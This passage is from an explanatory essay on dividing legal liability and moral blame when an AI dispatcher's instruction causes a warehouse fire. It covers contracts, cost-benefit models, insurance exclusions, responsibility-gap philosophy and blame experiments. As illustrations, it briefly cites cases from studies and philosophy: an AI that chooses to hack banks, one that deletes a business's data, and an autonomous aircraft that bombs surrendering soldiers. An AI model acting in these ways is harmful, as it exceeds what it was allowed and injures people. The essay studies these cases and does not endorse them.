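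Anthropic also makes customers responsible for deciding where human review is appropriate and requires them to warn users to check factual statements independently. A term like this would help the AI company argue that the firm should bear a larger share of the fault, at least if the workers had time to check.

Some lawmakers want to limit such contracts. The AI LEAD Act would make terms that "unreasonably" limit a developer's liability unenforceable, but it does not define that word. Colorado's act voids terms that indemnify a developer or operator for its own violations of discrimination law, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Companies may still insure against those claims.

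A firm negotiating before an accident could ask for a separate, higher cap for damage to outsiders' property, an indemnity for design defects, and proof that the AI company's insurance covers the dispatcher. A small customer may get none of these, but it would at least learn from the refusal how much of the risk it is taking on.

### The cheapest way to prevent the fire

Apportionment rules divide a loss that has already happened, but they also affect what companies do before the next one. Economists therefore ask which party can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

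Suppose the dispatcher issues 10,000 directives a year and one in 10,000 causes a $1,000,000 loss. With no precautions, the expected loss is $1,000,000 a year. The firm could have a worker check every directive at $20 each, or $200,000 a year. The AI company could instead spend $300,000 a year on a design fix that halves the errors. The table adds the cost of each precaution to the losses that remain.

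| Precaution | Workers catch 90% of errors | Workers catch 20% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Checks only | $300,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Design fix only | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Both | $550,000 | $900,000 |

If workers catch 90% of errors, checking is much cheaper than the fix. If they catch 20%, checking costs exactly as much as it saves, and the fix is better. To find the point where the two cost the same, let *c* be the share of errors that workers catch:

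$200,000 + (1 − *c*) × $1,000,000 = $800,000

This gives *c* = 0.4. Above 40% the checks are cheaper, and below it the fix is.

The catch rate depends on whether workers notice an error and then refuse to carry it out. If 80% would notice that the oxidiser was being placed beside the fuel, but only half of those would refuse, the catch rate is 40%. A firm that measured only whether staff recognise dangerous combinations would estimate the rate at 80% and rely on checks that barely match the fix.

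This is why evidence about resisting machines bears on who should pay. In the obedience experiments, about four to nine people in ten went along with a machine. Even if every worker noticed the danger, those rates would imply a catch rate of 10% to 60%, a range that includes the break-even point. A firm therefore needs results from its own warehouse, such as the test with water-filled drums.

A low catch rate doesn't automatically shift the loss to the AI company, though, because the firm can influence that rate through how it treats workers who refuse. If it stopped cutting their shifts and the rate rose from 20% to 60%, its expected losses would fall by $400,000 a year. Excusing the firm because its workers always obey would reward it for making them afraid to refuse.

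The numbers also depend on how many customers share the fix. If one $300,000 fix serves ten identical warehouses that use the dispatcher, the cost is $30,000 per warehouse. The fix is then cheaper than checking alone unless workers catch at least 67% of errors, and doing both is cheapest for catch rates between 40% and 94%. A developer with many customers therefore has a stronger duty to remove a common error than the figures for one warehouse imply.

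Checks can also be cheaper. If only 500 directives a year involve chemicals, and every dangerous error is among them, the firm can check just those for $10,000. Checking alone would then beat the single-warehouse fix at any catch rate above 21%.

### When liability should fall on the operator

In theory, the firm could bear all the liability and the AI company would still make the fix. At a 20% catch rate, the fix saves the firm $500,000 a year and costs $300,000, so the firm should be willing to pay for it. This works only if the firm can tell whether the dispatcher has improved.

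That problem is central to the mathematical model in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026). An expert, such as a doctor, chooses between a safe option and a risky one that is more rewarding but may badly harm someone else. An AI system advises on whether the risk is worth taking. Its advice is correct when its information is sound, but has only a 50% chance of being correct when the system hallucinates. The expert can pay to check for hallucinations and catches a fixed share of them, which is assumed rather than measured.

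The developer can spend money to make the system more accurate than existing technology allows. The expert sees the system's price but not how much the developer spent on accuracy. Both can pay any damages in full, and the expert's reputation may also suffer.

If the operator (here, the expert) is liable, they check and take risks exactly when they should, because they bear the consequences. But the developer doesn't invest in extra accuracy, since customers can't see the improvement and won't pay more for it. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the expert may check too little and take too many risks because someone else will pay. An expert who worries about their reputation and knows they won't check may instead avoid the AI even when using it would be worthwhile.

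De Chiara and colleagues find that operator liability can be better than developer liability only if it leads to checking that is worth its cost and the system's starting accuracy is in a middle range. A very inaccurate system is not worth using for high-risk decisions under either rule. Once the system is accurate enough, developer liability is better, because checking adds little and only the developer can improve the system further. For low-risk activities, developer liability is always better.

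The paper illustrates this with a harm of 20, a gain of 4 from the risky option, a 30% chance that the risky option is harmful, and checks that cost 0.2 and catch 80% of hallucinations. Solving its equations with these and its other example values shows that operator liability is better when the system starts out free of hallucinations between about 14% and 65% of the time. Since a hallucinating system is still right half the time, this range corresponds to correct advice in about 57% to 83% of cases. These figures illustrate the argument and don't show whether real systems fall within that range.

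The warehouse example shows that how accurate a system must be depends on the stakes. Even with one dangerous error in 10,000 directives, a loss of $1,000,000 per error means an expected loss of $100 per directive, so a $20 check is worthwhile if it catches more than a fifth of errors. If the rate fell to one in 100,000, the expected loss would be $10, and even a perfect check would cost more than it saved. Making the firm liable so that it checks every directive would then be pointless.

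Users who are better trained to catch errors can also lead a liable developer to invest less in accuracy than it should. In the model, a user who catches 80% of hallucinations reduces the developer's gain from each improvement in accuracy by 80%.

One compromise is to make the operator liable unless it checked for errors, and the developer liable if it did. De Chiara and colleagues show that this rule leads to too much checking, some of it done only to shift liability. For low-risk activities, these wasteful checks are more likely when the operator is bad at finding errors, because liability shifts to the developer only if the check finds nothing. A law that excused any firm whose supervisor had approved the directive could likewise favour firms with inattentive supervisors.

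The model's main weakness for workplaces is its assumption that the same person consults the AI, checks its output and bears the liability. In the warehouse, the worker checks and the firm pays, so liability improves the checking only if the firm gives workers time to check and stops punishing them for refusing instructions. The result about investment also depends on the public being unable to observe the AI's accuracy. If they could, operator liability would produce the best outcome in the model, which is a good argument for publishing independent test results.

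Contracts might also help. In 2023 Microsoft announced that it would protect paying customers sued for copyright infringement over its AI's output, and De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can commit a developer to avoiding infringement. An AI company that promised to pay for fires would have the same reason to block oxidisers from the fuel bay.

### Strict liability or fault

Even when checks catch 90% of errors, an expected loss of $100,000 a year remains. Under a fault rule, a company that checks properly has not been negligent, so its neighbours bear that loss. Under strict liability, the company pays it and must count it as a cost of using the dispatcher. Strict liability is fairer to the neighbours, who gain nothing when pallets move faster.

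Strict liability is also easier for courts to apply. To apply a fault rule well, a judge would need to estimate how often the system errs, how often those errors are caught and how much a fix would cost, all from records that the companies control. A strictly liable company has the records and can do the calculation itself.

But strict liability for the developer alone could be wasteful. If the AI company paid for every fire, the firm would have little financial reason to check. The AI company would make its fix, and the total cost would be $800,000 a year, when checks by capable workers would have brought it down to $300,000. Letting the AI company recover part of the damages from a firm that carelessly skipped the checks would largely solve this problem. The AI LEAD Act would make developers strictly liable for defective AI systems, but it mostly lets careless operators out of the case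 and so loses this advantage.

In the warehouse case, the AI company should probably be strictly liable when the dispatcher is defective, and the firm should be liable when its own carelessness contributed. Each should owe the neighbour the whole loss and be able to claim contribution from the other. The main objection is that small developers could not afford this without insurance.

### What insurers now exclude

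A business's general liability policy normally covers damage to other people's property. Older policies do not mention AI, so they may cover losses it causes, which insurers call "silent" cover. According to the law firm Fenwick, insurers are now adding terms that explicitly address AI, and these more often exclude such losses than cover them.

Many American insurers use standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, which Carrier Management (2026) describes:

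| Form | Policy it changes | What it excludes if generative AI is involved |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

The first exclusion could remove the logistics firm's cover for the fire, and the third could remove the AI company's. The second would leave the fire covered. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition of generative AI as a learning system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses". A dispatcher built on a language model would probably meet this definition because it writes its instructions as text, but one that applied fixed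 rules would not.

Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) notes that the exclusions apply to losses "arising out of" generative AI. An insurer would say that the fire arose out of the directive, and the firm could reply that it arose from a leaking drum and a worker who ignored the label. American courts often read "arising out of" broadly, so the firm should not count on winning. Jones Day adds that cyber or property policies may cover business interruption when a logistics platform fails, but that coverage would replace the firm's own lost income and not pay the neighbour.

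Another insurer, Berkley, has an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. Carrier Management says it reportedly extends to failing to spot AI content made by someone else. A fire safety engineer with such a policy might not be covered for passing on a wrong distance that a chatbot gave, or for trusting a colleague's report without realising that AI had written it.

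Nobody yet knows how many policies contain these terms. In July 2026 Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected insurers to adopt the forms quickly but thought some would charge extra for AI risks instead of excluding them. No leading case has settled how courts will read the exclusions.

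If these exclusions spread, they will make the bankruptcy scenario more likely. A small AI company without product cover might be unable to pay its $350,000, and joint liability would pass the bill to a logistics firm whose own insurer might also refuse to pay. If the neighbour has property insurance, that insurer would then bear the loss.

Insurance that does cover AI can weaken incentives too, if every warehouse pays the same premium. A firm whose workers catch 90% of errors has an expected loss of $100,000 a year, and one whose workers catch 20% has an expected loss of $800,000. Basing premiums on expected loss would give the second firm a reason to improve. Insurers could ask for the results of the drum test before setting the premium, as they already ask about sprinklers.

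## Judging moral responsibility

Once the companies and their insurers have paid the neighbour, people may still disagree about who behaved badly. Colleagues have to decide whether to forgive the worker, and the manager may keep thinking about the near miss in March. The court's percentages don't help much with these judgments, because the court set them to divide the compensation.

### Control and knowledge

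On the usual philosophical view, a person is to blame for a harm only if they controlled what they did and either knew the relevant facts or were at fault for not knowing them. Control means a real choice between alternatives. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from much the same conditions.

An instruction alone hardly reduces people's control over what they do. A worker told by a dispatcher to move a pallet could still leave it in the aisle and phone someone. A threat reduces control more because it makes the consequences of refusing worse. If the threat is dismissal, a worker with two children and no savings deserves less blame for giving in than a colleague who could quickly find another job. Feeling that the dispatcher is responsible, as many people do under orders, does not reduce the worker's control.

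Directives more often affect what people know, as when the oxidiser is labelled as detergent on both the screen and the drums. But ignorance excuses people only if they are not to blame for it. Someone who doesn't recognise the hazard symbol because they skipped the course on chemicals is ignorant through their own earlier choice, which isn't true if their employer never ran the course.

The worker in the warehouse case didn't know that a fire would start, but had enough doubts to see that somebody should check. The worker was at fault for not checking, though this is a much smaller fault than knowingly starting a fire.

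### Blame, explanation and repair

A person is to blame if they acted badly, so that it would be fitting for the victim to resent them or for them to feel guilty. Someone who owes an explanation must tell the people affected what they did and why, while someone who owes repair must apologise, pay or put things right.

A person can owe one of these without the others. The worker who trusted the detergent label is not to blame for the fire but should still tell the neighbour what was on the screen. An investor who buys the logistics firm after the fire did nothing wrong but now owns a company that owes repair. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame the driver, but we would think less of him if he showed no regret.

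"I followed the AI" can therefore explain an action well but do little to excuse it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people expect an account of what happened when something goes wrong, and that complex systems make that account harder to give. Managers may be unable to explain why the AI dispatcher chose bay 14, but they can still explain why they bought the system, what they tested and why nobody acted on the report in March.

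### When to defer to a machine that knows more

Trusting a better-informed source is often the responsible choice. A ship's officer who ignores the radar in fog because the sea looks clear risks other people's lives. Matthias points out that people can't supervise a machine that has more information than they do, such as a car's navigation computer or a cancer-detection system in a rural area with no pathologist.

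A person who defers to a machine still has to do so sensibly, which means deferring only on questions where the machine has an advantage. The AI dispatcher has an advantage on only part of what the worker needed to know. It can track which of several hundred bays are empty, but the worker standing in front of the drums can read the label at least as well as it can.

Moral questions are harder to delegate. Suppose the dispatcher had added that a small fire risk was acceptable because a late lorry would cost the firm $5,000. Better data about the bays can't settle how much danger the neighbour should bear for somebody else's profit. Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), argues that people who take a moral claim on trust may end up with a true belief but don't understand why it is true, and that good people need this understanding.

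A manager who knows that a bonus is distorting their judgement may act better by listening to a wiser friend, and a reliable AI could help in the same way. But the manager would still have to justify the decision to the neighbour exposed to the risk, and "the AI thought the risk was fine" gives the neighbour no reason to accept it. People most need to judge for themselves when the harm would be grave, when it would fall on people who never agreed to the risk, and when they can see the wrong without expertise, as in deciding whether to shoot prisoners.

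### The argument for a responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a supposed case in which an AI system contributes to harm and nobody can fairly be blamed. Matthias argues for such gaps roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they could control and foresee.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manual tells the operator what to expect. The operator answers for normal use, and the manufacturer answers if the machine departs from its specification.
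3. A machine that keeps learning changes its behaviour in use, and has to make mistakes in order to learn.
4. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then predict or control what it does in a particular case.
5. So it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible for those actions.

One of his examples is a lift system that learns an office tower's traffic patterns. One day it leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had altered its own settings since installation.

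The fourth step is the weak one. A man who drops bricks from a motorway bridge can't predict which car he will hit, but he knows the kind of harm he is risking, and that is enough to blame him. Matthias dismisses statistical predictions in a footnote, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best doesn't rule out errors. But blaming someone for taking a risk doesn't require certainty about the outcome. If the AI company knows that one directive in 10,000 is dangerous, it can be responsible for selling the dispatcher at that error rate, even though nobody could have predicted which pallet would be involved.

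In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and argues that neither the programmers, the commander nor the machine can fairly be held responsible. The programmers may have warned of the danger, and a machine that makes its own choices will sometimes make ones they neither predicted nor encouraged. The commander sent the aircraft but did not choose the target. The machine can't be punished because it can't suffer. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

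*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* replies that it is incoherent to describe a machine as genuinely making decisions but not being responsible for them. Sparrow has an answer in the example of child soldiers. They make real choices, and their commanders don't fully control them, yet they are too young to bear full responsibility. The comparison makes it believable that a machine could make decisions without being fully responsible for them. But it also suggests an objection to Sparrow, since most people would blame the adult who gave a child a rifle, however unpredictable the child was.

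### When a person carries out the act

Both arguments are mainly about machines that act by themselves. A person carries out a directive, so at least one person had some control over the last step. Sparrow does consider a fighter pilot who fires because an AI display marks an aircraft as hostile. He asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the display was wrong, and leaves the question open.

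Whether the pilot is to blame depends on what the pilot could have known. If the display was reliable, nothing else contradicted it and there were only two seconds to decide, the pilot had control but not knowledge, and is not to blame. This leaves a responsibility gap only if everyone involved earlier also acted well. If a contractor hid test failures, or a commander ignored reports of misidentified aircraft, the contractor or commander is to blame.

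In the warehouse case, the worker, the firm and the AI company were all at fault, so there was no responsibility gap. There would have been a gap only if the records had misled the worker, the firm had tested the dispatcher and acted on every warning, and the AI company had looked for dangerous combinations and found none. That could happen in another case, but it is premature to conclude that there is a gap before investigating these facts.

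### Ways to fill the gap

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that AI leaves us with nobody to hold responsible, partly because we hold people responsible in several ways, and if one fails, others remain. Often people can be held responsible for earlier choices, such as what to test, which tasks to hand over and when to switch a system off. This covers most real accidents, but not the rare one in which all those choices were reasonable. In that case, it would be dishonest to invent a fault afterwards because the outcome was terrible.

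Others think people can take on responsibility without having been at fault. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, which a person of high enough standing accepts in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. In *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), Maximilian Kiener denies that a commander can volunteer for blame and punishment in this way, but argues that people can make themselves answerable for the harm, even after it has happened.

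Kiener's version is more convincing. A promise can create a duty to explain or to pay, much as signing a guarantee creates a debt. But it can't make a careful person guilty of carelessness, and punishing a volunteer for a wrong they didn't commit seems to be only for show. At the warehouse, it would be useful for a named director to promise to meet anyone the dispatcher harms, explain what the firm knows and make sure the firm pays.

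Trystan Goetze's *Mind the Gap* (2022) goes further and argues that computing professionals ought to take responsibility for what their systems do even when they are not at fault, because their work ties them morally to the results. Williams's lorry driver is in a similar position. But hundreds of engineers may have worked on one model, and an apology from all of them could mean very little to the neighbour. The duty seems stronger for people who led the project or profited most from it.

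John Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), suggests that some responsibility gaps may be welcome. Some decisions, such as which of two patients gets the last ventilator, leave a moral stain whatever is chosen, and letting a machine decide could spare a doctor from carrying it for life. The idea is humane, but somebody still has to choose the rule the machine applies, and the family of the patient who died will want to hear from that person. The argument doesn't apply to the oxidiser, because choosing a different bay would not have been tragic.

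### Blame that lands on the nearest person

The opposite danger is that people blame someone too readily. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver.

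Her main case is Air France Flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled. Neither he nor his colleague could feel what the other was doing with the controls. At one point the angle of the wings became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

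Elish describes how American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but nobody had yet replaced the ones on this aircraft. The two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated systems, so they had little practice flying by hand in an emergency.

Elish accepts that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover. Her case is therefore better evidence that the public overlooked other people's faults than that the pilots had none.

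A lower court acquitted Air France and Airbus in 2023, finding that they had made mistakes but that nobody had proved these caused the crash. On 21 May 2026, 17 years after the crash, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of €225,000. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026), the presiding judge said that the lower court had overlooked the "causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred". DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that both companies said they would appeal.

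Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation machine, to give several patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technicians that it had delivered nothing. The press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technicians could not have known, and that investigators had spent months on the causes before the story became public. Anyone judging the warehouse worker in the first week should keep that delay in mind, because the worker's mistake is visible immediately and the AI company's design records are not.

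### How observers divide the blame

Experiments give some idea of how people judge these cases. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), British and American participants each read one short story about a human and an AI whose actions led to the hacking of bank accounts, then rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100. More than 50 people read each story.

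| Story | Human's blame | AI's blame |
|---|---|---|
| The human orders the AI to hack banks | 87 | 47 |
| The human asks the AI for money, and the AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI orders the human to hack banks | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asks the human for money, and the human chooses hacking | 94 | 26 |

An AI that carried out a criminal order scored 47, while a human who carried out the same order from an AI scored 87. People apparently expect a human, but not a machine, to refuse. They might judge the warehouse worker somewhat less harshly, because hacking a bank is obviously a crime, while storing a pallet looks like routine work.

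Observers seem to shift about as much responsibility onto an AI adviser as onto a human one, much like the people who took advice in the die-rolling experiment. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people judged decision-makers who had followed selfish advice. The responsibility score, which was higher when people shifted more responsibility to the adviser, averaged 37.8 for human advisers and 35.7 for AI advisers. The difference was statistically significant but too small to matter much.

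Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked what happens to the blame that people first put on an AI. Their 199 American mock jurors each read two of four stories, including one about a leaked manuscript and one about an AI that deleted a business's data. The jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. About 36% of them gave the AI some fault in at least one story. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI cannot legally bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

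One participant assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When the AI was excluded, the victim's share rose to 25% and the user's to 45%, while the company's fell to 30%. This was an extreme case, but in 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, at least part of its share went to the victim or the user rather than the company. Some of that is arithmetic, since everyone else's share grows when one party is removed. After adjusting for this, blame still shifted from the company to the victim or the user in 27% of the answers.

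That lower figure is the better measure of bias against users and victims, but it comes from only 26 answers. Even so, it gives lawyers reason to worry about a jury that wants to blame the software.

### Whether these judgments are evidence of what is fair

If most people blame a worker, that is some evidence that the worker did wrong, because ordinary judgments respond to things that matter morally. Nguyen and colleagues also asked participants whether each party had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it. When these answers supported blaming one party more than another, participants gave that party at least as much fault 84% of the time. Randomly shuffling the shares of fault would have produced this result 58% of the time.

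The amounts of blame were much less consistent. When two parties matched on every factor, participants assigned them shares within ten points of each other in only 37% of cases, compared with 27% by chance. The judgments are therefore better evidence of how the parties rank in blame than of how much each deserves.

Irrelevant details can also change people's judgments of blame. In one of their later experiments, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The human still asked only for money, but received an average blame rating of 28, compared with 50 when the story described a single AI. The researchers recruited the two groups separately, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. Still, it is hard to justify blaming the human so much less because of how the AI is described. A company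 should not be able to reduce its manager's blame by describing the AI dispatcher as two components.

It is useful to ask people the reason for their judgment and check whether that reason still supports the judgment when the facts change. "The worker saw the label" passes this test, but "the worker was the last to touch it" fails because it would also be true of a worker whom the label had deceived.

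### Whether the AI could be to blame

Sparrow argues that blaming a machine makes sense only if punishing it could, and that punishment requires something that can suffer in a way that moves us. If we punished a machine and later found it innocent, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged it. Deleting the dispatcher would not meet this test. A machine that did meet it would be a moral person, so there would be no point in sending it to war in place of soldiers.

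*Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in The Gradient, takes the other side. The case for blaming machines is strongest if blame is mainly a way of changing behaviour and affirming standards. An AI that could understand a complaint, give its reasons and act differently next time could then be a target for blame, whether or not it suffered. We can't rule out future systems like this. But developers can already correct AI systems by retraining them, without resenting them, and we have no reason to think a dispatcher that sorts pallets requires anything more.

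Another objection, raised in *Rethinking personhood and agency*, is the practical one that people who treat an AI as an agent may excuse harm by saying that "the system decided". One mock juror in Nguyen and colleagues' study gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the business data and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Reminding jurors that software has no feelings may not help much, since participants who saw more of a mind in AI were barely more likely to blame it.

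This objection assumes that blaming the machine leaves less blame for people. Many observers do reason that way, but they are mistaken.

### Why blame is not a fixed sum

The payments to the neighbour have to add up to $1,000,000, so if one party pays more, another can pay less. Blame doesn't have to add up to a fixed amount, so three people who each knowingly ignore a danger can each be fully to blame for what follows, and nobody is to blame if everyone took proper care.

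If investigators discover that the AI company had known for a year, without telling anyone, that the dispatcher ignored hazard labels, the company looks much worse. But the worker is no less to blame, because the discovery doesn't change the worker's conduct. The worker still saw the label, had doubts and could have made the phone call.

If the investigators discover that the firm had sacked the last two people who questioned a directive, the worker is less to blame and the firm is more to blame. Both changes follow from the sackings, but neither causes the other. The worker is less to blame because refusing would have been riskier, and this would be just as true if the pressure had come from a collapsing job market for which nobody was responsible.

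If the fire required both the misplaced pallet and a drum the supplier had sealed badly, the worker arguably contributed less to it than someone who set fire to the building. But the supplier's guilt isn't the reason, because the worker's contribution would be the same if frost had cracked the seal.

The French appeal court called Air France and Airbus "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash of Flight 447. As a moral judgment, "solely" would need evidence about the pilots as well as the companies' faults. The families' lawyers argued, for example, that nobody had trained the pilots to handle this emergency at high altitude. If that is true, the pilots are less to blame because they could not be expected to handle it, not because the companies behaved badly.

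In the warehouse, the manager is to blame for ignoring the near miss, the dispatcher's designers for leaving out an obvious rule, and the worker for not stopping to ask. If the AI company's secret came out, a court might cut the worker's share of the damages from 10% to 5%, but the worker would still owe the neighbour the same apology.
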